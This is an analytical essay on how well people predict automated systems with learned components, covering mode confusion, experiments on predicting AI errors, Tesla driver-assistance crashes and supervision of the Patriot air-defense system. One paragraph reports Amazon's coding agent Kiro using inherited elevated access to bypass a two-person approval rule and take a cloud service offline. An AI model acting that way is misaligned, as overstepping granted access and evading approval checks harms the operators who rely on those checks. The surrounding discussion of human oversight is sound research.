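A system with a learned component usually still has modes, because written rules act on the component's output, and an operator can misread either the rules or the component. Suppose a car is following a truck at 50 miles per hour, with its cruise control set to 70. The road bends toward a low sun, and the camera unit stops recognizing the truck. Under a written rule, the car returns to its set speed when it detects no vehicle ahead, so it accelerates toward the truck. A driver who knew that low sun blinds the camera might have expected the car to stay at 50, and one who knew the rule might not have expected the camera to fail. The display could correctly show that the car had stopped following a vehicle, but it would not show that the truck was still there.

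If a driver predicts the camera correctly 95% of the time and the rule correctly 90% of the time, and the two are independent, the driver gets both right in

0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%

of cases. The remaining 14.5% is almost the sum of the two error rates. Some of those misreadings would make no difference to what the car does, so the rate of actual surprises would be lower.

Spazian and colleagues described weapons as "systems of systems" that join algorithms to sensors, controls and other parts. They warned of hidden interactions between these parts and thought such interactions may be more likely in systems that rely on machine learning, though they did not estimate how much more likely.

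AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps for a user, also combine learned behavior with settings that people choose. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure. They found that what a user can do about a failure depends on how much the agent completes before a person is next involved. Whoever deploys the agent sets that amount, so the same model can fail differently on the same task under different settings. In this respect the setting resembles an engagement mode.

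In one 2025 case, Amazon assigned its coding agent Kiro to fix a bug. The agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule that required two people to approve changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. To foresee this, someone would have had to predict what the agent would try and know what its inherited access allowed.

Wang and colleagues collected incidents that had caused harm or controversy, so their numbers don't measure how often agents surprise people. They also observed that earlier research on supervisory control covered trained operators of machines with fixed functions, whereas anyone can give an agent an open-ended task in ordinary language. We can reasonably expect the older findings about mode confusion to apply to these users too, but the aviation studies did not test whether they do.

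### Are written rules any easier?

Mauro and colleagues questioned pilots about rule-based automation, and the pilots explained it poorly enough to cast doubt on the contrast in predictability between rule-based and learned systems. Endsley accepted that conventional automation is already complex and opaque, and that it surprises people in conditions they rarely encounter.

Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, argued that AI intensifies the known problems of automation without changing their structure. In their example, users of a heating system run by a neural network may not know when or why the heater will turn on, but users of older automation had the same trouble. The paper proposes a framework and does not test how much worse AI makes these problems.

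Schrills and Franke are probably right about operators in the middle of a surprise. The Lion Air pilots had no description of MCAS, so a printed list at Boeing could not help them. Such a list is more useful before and after the event, to engineers and instructors. When crews reported that the A320 had unexpectedly started to climb, Airbus could find the mode change responsible and remove it. If a camera unit fails in fog, its engineers can train it on more pictures of fog, but they must then retest it to see whether it has become worse at something else. Instructors can teach a rule that pilots have misunderstood, but with a network they can only pass on examples of its mistakes.

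A learned component may also fail so much less often that it causes fewer surprises overall. Suppose that in 1,000 uses a rule-based detector fails 10 times and its operators foresee half of the failures, while a learned one fails once and they don't foresee it. The learned detector is much harder to predict but causes only one surprise, compared with five for the rule-based one. Endsley would reply that operators pay less attention to reliable automation and are less able to take over when it fails, so the one surprise may do more damage than any of the five. Which effect is larger will depend on the system.

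### Predicting without rules

People routinely predict one another without a list of rules. A driver at a junction can usually tell that the car opposite will wait. One method, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, is to predict what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. *All Boxes Are Black* (2020), an essay on prediction and control, defends using this method when lower-level descriptions are no help, but warns that it can often be hazardous.

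People can predict each other well partly because they have similar senses and similar ideas about what matters. Systems trained on human writing or human-labeled pictures learn many of the categories people use, so thinking of them in human terms is a fair guide to how they will handle ordinary inputs. It is likely to be a worse guide near the error boundary, where operators most need one. Dog handlers also learn to predict an animal whose senses differ greatly from theirs, but they may spend years with the same dog, whereas an update can change an automated system's behavior overnight.

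A system that could explain itself might make up for the missing rules. Endsley cited several studies in which explanations helped, but thought that existing methods were often more useful to developers than to users, who may have no time to read an explanation during an emergency. An explanation may also be false. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) examined explanations that a language model wrote about another program's behavior, some of which were well-formed but wrong. The paper assumes that such explanations would mislead an operator, but acknowledges that it did not test this and that an operator might notice the mismatch.

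Some learned behavior is also regular enough to need no explanation. A camera unit that fails whenever the sun is low follows a simpler rule than the 737's go-around mode, which levels the aircraft off only if three conditions are true. According to Endsley, researchers have sometimes extracted understandable rules from learned systems. Learned behavior is therefore only generally harder to predict, with many exceptions. Even when learned behavior is regular, the pattern may not hold in cases nobody has seen. The designer of a written rule can usually check this by reading the rule, while the engineers of a learned component have to run more tests.

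### Restricting the inputs

Designers and users can also limit what a learned component has to deal with. If they hold 12 of the 20 features constant, only

2⁸ = 256

combinations remain, and a tester could try every one in a day. A camera that checks bottles on a factory line, always under the same lamp and from the same angle, comes close to this.

The ICRC accepted that limits on a system's task, surroundings, area and period of operation can make its effects more predictable. Similarly, *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organization PAX, noted that some older weapons with autonomous functions respond only to simple targets such as incoming projectiles, so an operator is more likely to understand what might trigger them. Such limits are the best answer to the argument that learned behavior is unpredictable, because they work even if nobody can explain the component's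 internal process.

However, these limits help only while the system operates within them. Safeguard's logic suited the edge of space, but not the lower altitudes where Patriot used it. The factory camera is also outside its limits if the lamp over the bottles fails, and someone has to notice the failure.

Designers can build some limits into the machine, for instance by allowing automatic steering only on highways that the manufacturer has mapped. The driver then has to know where the mapped road ends and what the car will do there. The car may hand over control, slow down or carry on with fewer functions, and each is a mode change that the driver did not command.

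## What people manage to predict about learned systems

A learned system has no list of rules for operators to study, so only experiments can show how well people predict its behavior. The most useful experiments pay people for correct predictions, or for decisions that depend on them. Many others measure trust or satisfaction, but people can trust a system and be satisfied with it while predicting it badly.

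### Learning where an AI goes wrong

Bansal and colleagues, who described the error boundary, also tested in 2019 whether people could learn one. They hired online workers to play a game in which they decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. An AI adviser called Marvin recommended an answer for each object, and the worker could accept it or press a button that computed the correct one. Workers could not judge the objects themselves, because the game generated the rule for defects at random. They could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

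Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing the answer earned nothing. If *p* is the chance that Marvin is right, accepting pays on average when

4*p* > 16(1 − *p*), or *p* > 0.8.

In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One worker learned to overrule it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to overrule it on those too. After another mistake on a small red circle, the worker apparently realized that color didn't matter and made no more mistakes. Most of the worker's mistakes came before round 45.

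Workers earned more when one combination of two features, such as red and square, triggered Marvin's errors than when either of two combinations did. They earned less when the objects had more features to track. In versions where Marvin was always right outside the pattern and wrong 70% or 85% of the time inside it, the share of workers making the best choice rose toward 100% with practice. That share stayed close to 50% in another version, where Marvin was also wrong 15% of the time outside the pattern.

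The last result is less discouraging than it looks. Outside the pattern, accepting Marvin's advice was worth an average of only

0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent,

compared with 4 cents when Marvin was always right there. A worker who had learned the pattern perfectly could press the compute button every time and give up very little. On the other hand, the researchers started with only 25 workers per version and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were not trying. They probably also removed some who tried and failed, which would make the task look easier than it was.

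The researchers wrote Marvin's error pattern themselves, so Marvin was not a learned system either. The game shows that people can learn an error boundary if it has a short description, but it can't tell us how often trained networks have such boundaries.

In related work, Bansal and colleagues found that a more accurate update can make the person and the AI perform worse together if the new version fails where the old one succeeded. For example, suppose Marvin is wrong about 20% of objects and a worker knows exactly which ones. Under the game's payoffs, the worker earns 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents per round. An update then halves the errors to 10%, but half of the remaining errors are on objects that the old version got right. If the worker keeps accepting Marvin's answers on the same objects, they earn 0.75 × 4 − 0.05 × 16 = 2.2 cents. The loss lasts only until they learn the new pattern, after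 which they can earn 3.6 cents.

People who understand a failure can sometimes prevent it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), a review of a research program on explainable AI, describes a strategy game in which researchers planted failures in the AI players. For example, an AI might stop attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the human player had an odd number of marines. People who noticed the pattern could lure the enemy elsewhere. The review suggested that a simple, consistent AI may be a better teammate than a more capable one that is hard to predict. Another study, *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, found that people who won more often with an AI partner also estimated its abilities better. This may be because understanding the AI helped them win, or because they learned what it could do by winning.

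### Guessing from one answer to the next

People who use a language model see its answers to a few questions and guess how it will do on the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 of these guesses. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and asked them to revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 kinds of test, including mathematics, law and literature.

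For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change people's estimate of whether it would answer the other correctly. This is often reasonable, because a correct answer about a television sitcom is little evidence of skill at arithmetic. People's predictions went wrong for skills that occur together in people but not in the model. For example, people saw a model correctly work out which position a soccer player ended up in after several swaps, and became more confident that it would solve a nearly identical puzzle, which it got wrong.

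Vafa and colleagues showed that a model can be at least as good as another on every question and still do worse in practice. For example, one model might do only arithmetic, while a second can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. People would give the first model only arithmetic and get correct answers. After seeing the second solve an advanced calculus problem, they would trust it with basic calculus too and get wrong answers.

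To look for this effect in real models, Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to imitate people's guesses and compared the simulated guesses with the answers of eight language models. The guesses matched GPT-4 best when trusting a wrong answer counted as heavily as rejecting a right one, but matched it worst when trusting a wrong answer counted 99 times as heavily. They concluded that larger models can give people false confidence.

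The second comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best model, a much smaller one called Alpaca, scored 0.392. With errors weighted so unequally, the score is almost entirely the average doubt about questions that the model got wrong. The simulated people therefore gave GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance of being right on questions it failed, and Alpaca 61%, a tiny difference that rests on 500 pairs of questions. The score also doesn't reflect that GPT-4 failed fewer questions overall. The clearer finding is that the simulated people were poor at predicting which questions any of the eight models would fail.

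*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) proposes that people expect an AI to find the same things hard that humans do. When given 414 school mathematics problems, ChatGPT got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, but it was no more likely to fail the problems that people found difficult. Yet for every extra 10 percentage points of people who had failed a problem, the 911 participants who predicted ChatGPT's performance lowered their estimate of its chance of success by about 3 points. Another 222 participants, who predicted the performance of a randomly chosen person, lowered their estimate by 6.5 points. People recognized that ChatGPT was different from a person but made only about half the adjustment needed.

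Feedback did not fully correct the mistake. In a second experiment, participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or an AI. After each choice, they saw whether it had succeeded.

| Type of problem | Human success rate | AI success rate | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 78% | 66% | Human |
| Hard for people | 23% | 66% | AI |

Participants then made a final choice for each type. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants gave it both types and 55% made the better choice for each. When Dreyfuss and Raux presented it as an impersonal "black box", 15% gave it both types and 73% made the better choice for each.

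Some of these errors were bad luck. A participant who split the 30 easy problems evenly would have seen 15 results each from the human and the AI, and the AI would have scored higher about one time in six. But both groups faced the same odds, so luck does not explain the difference between them well. The size of the effect is uncertain because the groups had only 59 and 58 people. Still, the experiment suggests that making a system seem human can make its errors harder to learn.

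### Experiments since 2025

He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked people to predict what a model would choose when there was no right answer, unlike the experiments with mathematics problems and test questions, in which people predicted whether a model would be right. In January 2025, 300 Americans made a series of decisions about money and then predicted the average choice of an AI chatbot acting for a human user. They earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of what OpenAI's GPT-4o chose.

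| Decision | People's own average | Average prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount bet out of 100 tokens, with a 35% chance of tripling it | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Amount bet out of 200 tokens, with a 50% chance of winning 2.5 times the bet | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Amount given to a stranger out of 100 tokens | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Chance of cooperating with a stranger in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

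In the study by He and colleagues, across all nine decisions that people also made for themselves, the average prediction was much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. In the first bet, people expected the AI to be slightly bolder than they were, but it was far more cautious. Individuals also tended to expect the AI to share their tastes, so generous people predicted a generous AI. The researchers found no sign that people with more experience of AI tools predicted better.

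In a September 2025 repeat of the experiment, 300 new people predicted other people's choices instead of the model's. Their predictions were much more accurate. For example, they predicted a 56% rate of cooperation, and the actual rate was 55%. This is the most direct evidence here that people predict a learned system worse than they predict one another. But the participants who predicted the model got no feedback and did not know which model it was, so the experiment measured their first impressions. The results also cover only one model. Newer models have since surpassed it and may behave more like people in these tasks.

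In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complicated. Participants then bid for the right to use it on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. Those who had seen one failure bid 27 cents on average, and those who had seen five bid 21 cents.

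If participants bid exactly what they thought a chance at the reward was worth, these bids imply that they expected success rates of 54% and 42%, after watching success rates of 90% and 50%. Participants may also have doubted their own ability to write instructions for the tool, or disliked the risk, so the bids are only a rough guide to what they predicted. Whether the failures were on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference, although Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy ones to put people off more. They suggested that people may accept an AI with unfamiliar weaknesses if their pattern is clear, much as people rely on calculators, which are superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else. They left the question of how easily people learn such patterns to future research.

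Teaching people how a system works does not always help them catch its errors. In *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026), 48 people wrote a job application letter with an AI writing assistant that sometimes suggested text with spelling or grammar mistakes. Half watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the rest watched one that also explained how it worked. The second group understood the assistant better but tended to accept more of the flawed suggestions, and their letters had more grammatical errors.

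That result may not be stable, because a pilot study with eight people had suggested the opposite. The researchers had also planted the mistakes, and a language model seldom makes spelling or grammar mistakes on its own, so someone who understood how the assistant worked had good reason not to check for them. The explanation might have helped more if it had described where the assistant was likely to fail.

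Researchers have been slow to follow up on the question Bansal and colleagues raised. Seven years after the Marvin experiment, *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) still noted that little research had compared different patterns of AI errors.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compared a learned system with a rule-based one doing the same job. Dreyfuss and Raux compared an AI with people, as did He and colleagues. Bansal and colleagues compared simple and complicated error patterns that they had written themselves. Mauro and colleagues scored pilots' explanations of rule-based automation, but comparing those scores with predictions about mathematics problems would make little sense.

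A fair test would compare two systems that do the same task and fail equally often, such as a vehicle detector that follows written rules and one trained on example pictures. Participants would watch each for the same number of trials and then predict its results on new pictures. Some would also get a description of how each system works, because being able to read the rules is supposed to be the main advantage of a rule-based system. Until someone runs a test like this, the claim that people predict learned systems less well than conventional automation rests on the theoretical argument and indirect evidence.

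### Drivers and their cars

Driver assistance is the largest field case. Many cars can now stay in their lane and keep their distance from the vehicle ahead, using both learned components and written rules. Most of their drivers have no special training.

Some drivers cannot tell what these systems are doing even when the display is correct. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, showed 80 people videos of the instrument panel of a Mercedes with this kind of system. Many struggled to tell when it had temporarily stopped steering, or why it had not responded to a vehicle ahead. A short lesson on the symbols helped only partly. The institute also surveyed more than 2,000 drivers about the names of five systems. For Tesla's "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the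 others. Many of these drivers had never used such a system, so the survey measures what people expect from a name, not how often drivers get confused on the road.

Endsley, an expert on automation, kept notes for six months while driving a Tesla Model S. In 2017 she reported mode confusion and unexpected interactions between modes. Given her expertise, these problems probably didn't come from ignorance of automation, but one driver's notes can't show how common they are.

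Rismani and colleagues cite research in which drivers who understood the logic of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, were better at overriding its unsafe behavior than drivers who knew only how to operate it. Their own result with the writing assistant was the opposite. This may be because a driver can use the logic of cruise control to work out when it will accelerate, but a writer can't use a general account of how a language model works to predict which sentence will contain a mistake.

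A US investigation of Tesla comes closer to testing the learned component. In October 2024 the road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating about 2.4 million cars after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian. In all four, the driver had been using Full Self-Driving, Tesla software that steers, accelerates and brakes but requires the driver to supervise it. NHTSA is concerned that the software may not detect when its cameras can no longer see well enough, or may not alert the driver in time.

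Even without an alert, a driver might foresee trouble in thick fog, because people see badly in fog too. Glare could be harder to judge, since a driver with sunglasses may see the road well enough when the camera does not. If drivers judge the camera by their own eyesight, as participants in the mathematics experiment judged ChatGPT by human ability, they will be surprised mainly in conditions that impair only the camera. This is a guess, because the investigation concerns how the cars behaved, not what drivers expected. Four crashes also cannot show how often the software fails to warn drivers.

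### The crash in Katy

On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver said that Full Self-Driving had been on. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report found that the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and that the car had reached more than 70 miles per hour (ABC13 Houston, *Tesla driver manually overrode FSD, reached speeds of more than 70 mph*, 2026). The report agreed with the county law enforcement's earlier findings (McClenagan, *Preliminary NTSB findings*, 2026). The Associated Press took the finding as a sign that the software was not at fault (*Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, 2026).

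The driver's statement and the finding can both be true, because a driver can override the software only while it is on. Degani's cruise control likewise stayed engaged while he overrode it. A driver who knows the software is on may not know that it has stopped controlling the speed.

That would be mode confusion, but the driver may instead have pressed the wrong pedal. A driver who means to brake but hits the accelerator feels the car surge forward and may press even harder, believing the brakes have failed. Norman would have called this a slip, because the driver meant to do the right thing but did something else. It also happens in cars with no automation. In 1989, after studying reports of sudden acceleration, NHTSA concluded that drivers had probably pressed the wrong pedal in most cases where it could find no fault in the car.

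| Explanation | What the driver meant to do | What the driver believed about the software |
|---|---|---|
| Mode confusion | Speed up, or rest a foot on the pedal | It would still slow the car when necessary |
| Pedal error | Brake | Could be right or wrong |
| Deliberate acceleration | Speed up | It was no longer controlling the speed |

Pressing the accelerator all the way fits pedal error somewhat better than mode confusion. A driver who thinks they are braking in an emergency will press as hard as they can, whereas one who only wants the software to drive a little faster has no reason to. But pressing it all the way fits deliberate acceleration just as well. Investigators could learn more from how suddenly the driver pressed the pedal, whether they ever touched the brake, and what the car did in the seconds before.

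The software could also have contributed to a pedal error. If it made an unexpected turn, a startled driver might reach for the brake and miss. A driver whose feet have been idle for several minutes may also be less sure where the pedals are. In these cases the crash would have begun with an automation surprise or a long period of inactivity, even though the driver understood the mode. Both explanations are plausible, but the preliminary findings reported in July do not establish either.

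Prosecutors have charged the driver with manslaughter, and the victim's family is suing the driver and Tesla, according to KPRC AM 950's *NTSB Says Tesla Driver Fully Accelerated Before Deadly Crash* (2026). The NTSB had not yet determined the cause of the crash. Campbell (2026) reported in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* that NHTSA was also investigating. The driver has a reason to blame the software, and Tesla has a reason to blame the driver, so the car's recorded data are more reliable than either account. The data show the pedal's position, but not what the driver thought pressing the pedal would do.

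Reports about automated systems often lack details of how the person and the system interacted. Wang and colleagues, who collected incidents involving AI agents, noted that this is among the least consistently recorded parts of an incident report. Crash statistics may therefore include how often driver-assistance systems were on but not how often drivers misunderstood them.

### From online workers and drivers to military crews

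None of these studies involved military crews supervising a weapon. The online workers had a few minutes of instruction and risked a few cents, and most drivers learn about their car's automation by using it. A military crew spends months learning one system, works as a team, and can practice in a simulator. Crews should therefore be better than online workers at learning a simple error boundary, especially if instructors tell them where it is.

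Operators' greatest disadvantage is likely to be a lack of feedback. If a quarter of the objects in the Marvin game were small circles, the worker who mastered the pattern after about 45 rounds had seen Marvin fail about 11 times. A component that fails 1% of the time would need about 1,100 uses to produce as many failures, and American Patriot batteries made only 11 engagements in the 2003 war. A simulator can supply more practice, but only with failures that its designers know about. If they leave out failures that occur in real use, the crew may become confident without knowing when the system fails.

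He and colleagues found that experience did not improve predictions, but this is weak evidence about crews because their participants were casual users whom nobody had trained to predict the model. The 737 pilots are a better comparison, and a military crew will probably have similar gaps in its knowledge of rare situations. A better manual would do less to fill those gaps if the system had a learned component.

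It is less clear whether crews would expect a machine to make more errors on the cases they find difficult themselves. Most people have strong intuitions about which mathematics problems are hard, but few about which radar returns are easy to confuse. Trained operators do have such intuitions and might wrongly assume that a learned classifier confuses the same returns they do. Researchers could test this with Dreyfuss and Raux's method, by asking operators to predict a classifier's answers on recorded tracks.

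Drivers, like crews, may have only seconds to react to a failure they have never seen before. Their difficulties with displays are a reason to test weapon displays on real operators, but don't show how often a trained crew would make the same mistakes. The importance of a consistent error pattern is the result most likely to apply to any operator.

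## What this means for supervising weapons

A crew supervising an automatic weapon can usually stop it, but they have to notice that an engagement is wrong, work out why, and act before the weapon fires. If they can abort a missile in flight, they have until just before it hits.

### How much time a veto needs

Let *N* be the time the crew takes to notice a problem, *D* the time to diagnose it and *A* the time to act. Let *T* be the time from the first visible sign of trouble to the last moment when the crew can stop the engagement. The veto works only if

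*N* + *D* + *A* < *T*.

Militaries rarely publish these times, but figures from other settings suggest how long they are. In the 747-400 experiment, pilots had not looked at 31% to 40% of automatic mode changes after 20 seconds. If a weapon crew did no better and *T* was 20 seconds, about a third of its vetoes would fail before anyone had begun to diagnose the problem. A loud alarm would shorten *N*, but the crew would still need time for the remaining steps. On Turkish Airlines flight 1951, the pilots took nine seconds to reach full thrust after the stall warning, although pilots train for stalls. On the USS Gettysburg, almost five minutes passed between the call to stop shooting and the cease-fire order, and the ship had fired both missiles within about a minute.

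The time available depends on the target. Bertuccelli's timings for short-range ballistic missiles show how quickly a salvo uses up that time. Suppose the missiles are in the air for 180 seconds, and the crew needs 20 seconds to detect the launch and 20 to prepare the last shot. That leaves 140 seconds to check targets one after another, enough for two missiles at 60 seconds each or 14 at 10 seconds each, though 10-second checks would probably not be very careful. Both numbers are too high because the interceptors also need time to reach their targets.

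Being able to abort a missile adds a little to *T*. An interceptor that averages 1,000 meters per second takes 15 seconds to reach an aircraft 15 kilometers away, so the crew would gain at most 15 seconds.

If the crew runs out of time, the weapon fires in automatic mode and doesn't fire in semi-automatic mode. Firing is worse if the target is a friendly aircraft, and not firing is worse if it is an incoming missile. Crews can't avoid both errors by vetoing every doubtful engagement. If Patriot crews had stopped every engagement in the 2003 war, they would have saved both friendly aircraft but let nine ballistic missiles through.

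The inequality also assumes that there is a sign to notice. The watch on Gettysburg had no warning that IFF had failed, so they never began responding to that problem.

### A learned classifier in the Patriot table

Suppose engineers replaced the part of Patriot that labels tracks with a network trained on recorded radar data, and changed nothing else. The table for the shootdown of April 2, 2003, when radar interference produced a false ballistic missile, would then look like this:

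| Engagement mode | Launcher status | What the radar picks up | Label from the network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Standby | Interference | Unknown until it appears | No launch |
| Automatic | Ready | Interference | Unknown until it appears | Patriot fires if the label is "ballistic missile" |
| Semi-automatic | Ready | Interference | Unknown until it appears | Patriot waits for the crew |
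| Automatic | Ready | A missile like those in the training data | Probably "ballistic missile" | Patriot probably fires |
| Automatic | Ready | The same interference, after a software update | Possibly different from before | Patriot fires if the label is "ballistic missile" |

The crew could still learn how mode, launcher status and label combine, because those rules are unchanged. An order to bring the launchers to ready would be the same mode error as in 2003. But nobody could look up which radar returns the network labels "ballistic missile". Even if a manual gave the rate at which the network mislabels friendly aircraft, such as one in 1,000, that would not help a crew decide whether the network had mislabeled the track in front of them.

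Mistakes would also take longer to diagnose. A crew that doubts a label assigned by written rules can compare the track's speed and height with the conditions for that label and see which ones the track met. If a network assigned the label, the crew may still decide from the speed and height that it makes no sense, but they can't trace how the network arrived at it.

Replacing Patriot's classification criteria with a neural network would have mattered less to the crews of 2003 than to investigators and instructors, because nobody had taught the crews when Patriot misclassified tracks. After the loss of the Tornado, British investigators could criticize the criteria Patriot used to recognize anti-radiation missiles. With a network, they would have had to run tests to find out which aircraft it confused with missiles.

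A learned classifier could still make friendly aircraft safer, even if the crew can rarely veto its mistakes in time. Suppose 10,000 friendly flights pass a battery in automatic mode. A rule-based classifier labels 50 as missiles, and the crew understands its weaknesses well enough to stop half of the engagements, so the battery fires at 25 aircraft. A learned classifier mislabels only 10, but its mistakes are so hard to foresee that the crew stops just one engagement, and the battery fires at nine aircraft. However, if enemy jamming unlike anything in the training data raises the number of mislabeled aircraft to 100, and the crew still stops a tenth of the engagements, the battery fires at 90.

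Whether the learned classifier is an improvement therefore depends mostly on how closely its tests resembled the war. The crew's ability to catch errors matters most when the tests were unlike the war, but that is also when the crew has the least experience of the errors.

### Recent failures of uncrewed boats and aircraft

So far, reported failures of military uncrewed vehicles in 2025 and 2026 show little about learned behavior. During a US Navy test off California in July 2025, an uncrewed boat stalled, and another ran into its side, went over its deck and landed in the water. Some weeks earlier, an uncrewed boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the sea. Reuters, which reported both accidents that August, attributed such incidents to software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and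 autonomy software from outside suppliers.

The Wall Street Journal later described a Navy exercise in May 2025 in which more than a dozen uncrewed boats rejected commands and shut themselves down as a precaution. This left them drifting, at risk of being hit by other vessels. Stopping is often a sensible response to a fault, but it is not always safe. The boat that was hit in July had stalled.

These look like ordinary software faults. When two programs misread each other's messages, engineers can usually find the message and correct the code. The people on the towing boat were presumably surprised that the boat behind them could start moving by itself, but we would need to know what they believed about its state before calling this mode confusion.

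The April 2026 crash of a YFQ-42 Dark Merlin, a prototype of an uncrewed aircraft meant to fly alongside piloted fighters, is harder to classify. The manufacturer's president, David Alexander, blamed a glitch in a newly designed, high-performance autopilot, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. A new autopilot may follow written rules, contain a trained network or combine the two. Even if this one contains a network, the glitch could have been in the conventional code around it.

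Investigators could attribute a failure to learned behavior only by showing that the conventional code worked as written and that the trained component gave the wrong output. None of these accounts does that. They do show that ordinary faults are enough to surprise the people around an uncrewed vehicle, and that replacing every trained component with written rules would not prevent such accidents.

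### Can anyone supervise such a weapon reliably?

After more than 35 years of work on Patriot and similar systems, Hawley wrote that people are very poor at supervisory control, and that it is in many respects unreasonable to expect them to do it reliably. Supervisors have to stay alert for long periods when nothing happens, and know enough about the wider situation to judge when to step in. American air-defense systems had operated for about 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. In Hawley's experience, developers considered the requirement met if there was a person at the console, but an automatic weapon with a poorly trained crew was in effect fully automatic.

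Hawley nevertheless supported highly automated defenses against large numbers of ballistic missiles. He warned that operators who supervise too closely because they distrust the system could be overwhelmed in such an attack. The arithmetic for a salvo supports this.

These positions are consistent if human control comes mainly from the decision to use automatic mode. Commanders make that decision before the attack, when they have time to consider what else is flying in the area. Once the missiles are in the air, the crew's veto is a weak backup. Hawley wanted users to accept that the system makes mistakes and to learn from experience when to trust it. He also wanted developers to find problems while they could still change the design, instead of leaving most of the evaluation to tests near the end.

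Hawley's evidence comes mainly from one system in one army, which by his own account trained its crews badly. Better-trained crews might do better. He pointed to aircraft carrier decks and nuclear submarines, where people do dangerous and unpredictable work with few accidents by staying wary and looking for small errors. But Armed Forces Journal cites research suggesting that people need several years of full-time work to become competent with a system like Patriot, and the Army tended to reassign them before then.

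Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who study international norms on the use of force, examined the same history in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021). They argued that decades of automated air defense have made it seem normal for operators to do very little in decisions to use force. They described the operator's remaining job as small but impossibly complex, because the operator must judge in seconds whether a machine has understood the situation. They worried that states would treat this limited role as an acceptable standard for newer autonomous weapons.

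Some governments draw the opposite lesson from the same precedent, arguing that militaries have used such weapons lawfully for decades with people in charge. Bode and Watts relied on well-known accidents, which can show how human control fails but not how often. Successful engagements are also limited evidence, because approving a correct recommendation does not show that a crew would have caught a wrong one. To find out, someone would have to give crews wrong recommendations in exercises and count how many they stop in time.

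### What American policy requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets out US policy on autonomous weapons. The January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot.

The operator's interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, give them feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Training and doctrine must help operators and commanders understand what the system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions. The weapon must complete its engagements within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or prompt the operator for further input. If the system's behavior changes, for example through machine learning, it must be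 tested again.

These are sensible answers to the problems pilots had with their autopilots. Status feedback helps an operator notice and diagnose a problem, and a clear off switch helps them act faster. But the directive sets no time limit for any of these steps. A display that takes a trained crew 30 seconds to interpret could meet the directive even if the weapon fires after 20 seconds.

The directive exempts some weapons from an extra review by senior officials. These include operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend staffed bases and vehicles against sudden or very large attacks and do not target people. Patriot and Aegis seem close to what the drafters had in mind. The exemption somewhat supports Bode and Watts, since it makes supervision in air defense a reason for less scrutiny.

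The American approach relies heavily on testing. Its main weakness, as the history of Patriot shows, is that testing protects people only if someone has the authority and the will to delay or restrict a weapon that does badly. The Army went to war in 2003 without fully correcting the misclassifications that tests had found. In a later test, J. Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, found that Patriot needed more expertise than Army training provided, according to Armed Forces Journal.

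### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapons and whose members decide by consensus. An expert group spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), addressed several of the problems that operators face by calling for understandable interfaces, training on a weapon's limits, and measures against automation bias, a form of over-trust. It also called for the people responsible for a weapon to be able to anticipate and control its effects, partly through limits on the types of targets and on the duration, area and number of engagements. The draft prohibited using a weapon if its effects in an attack could not be "anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires.

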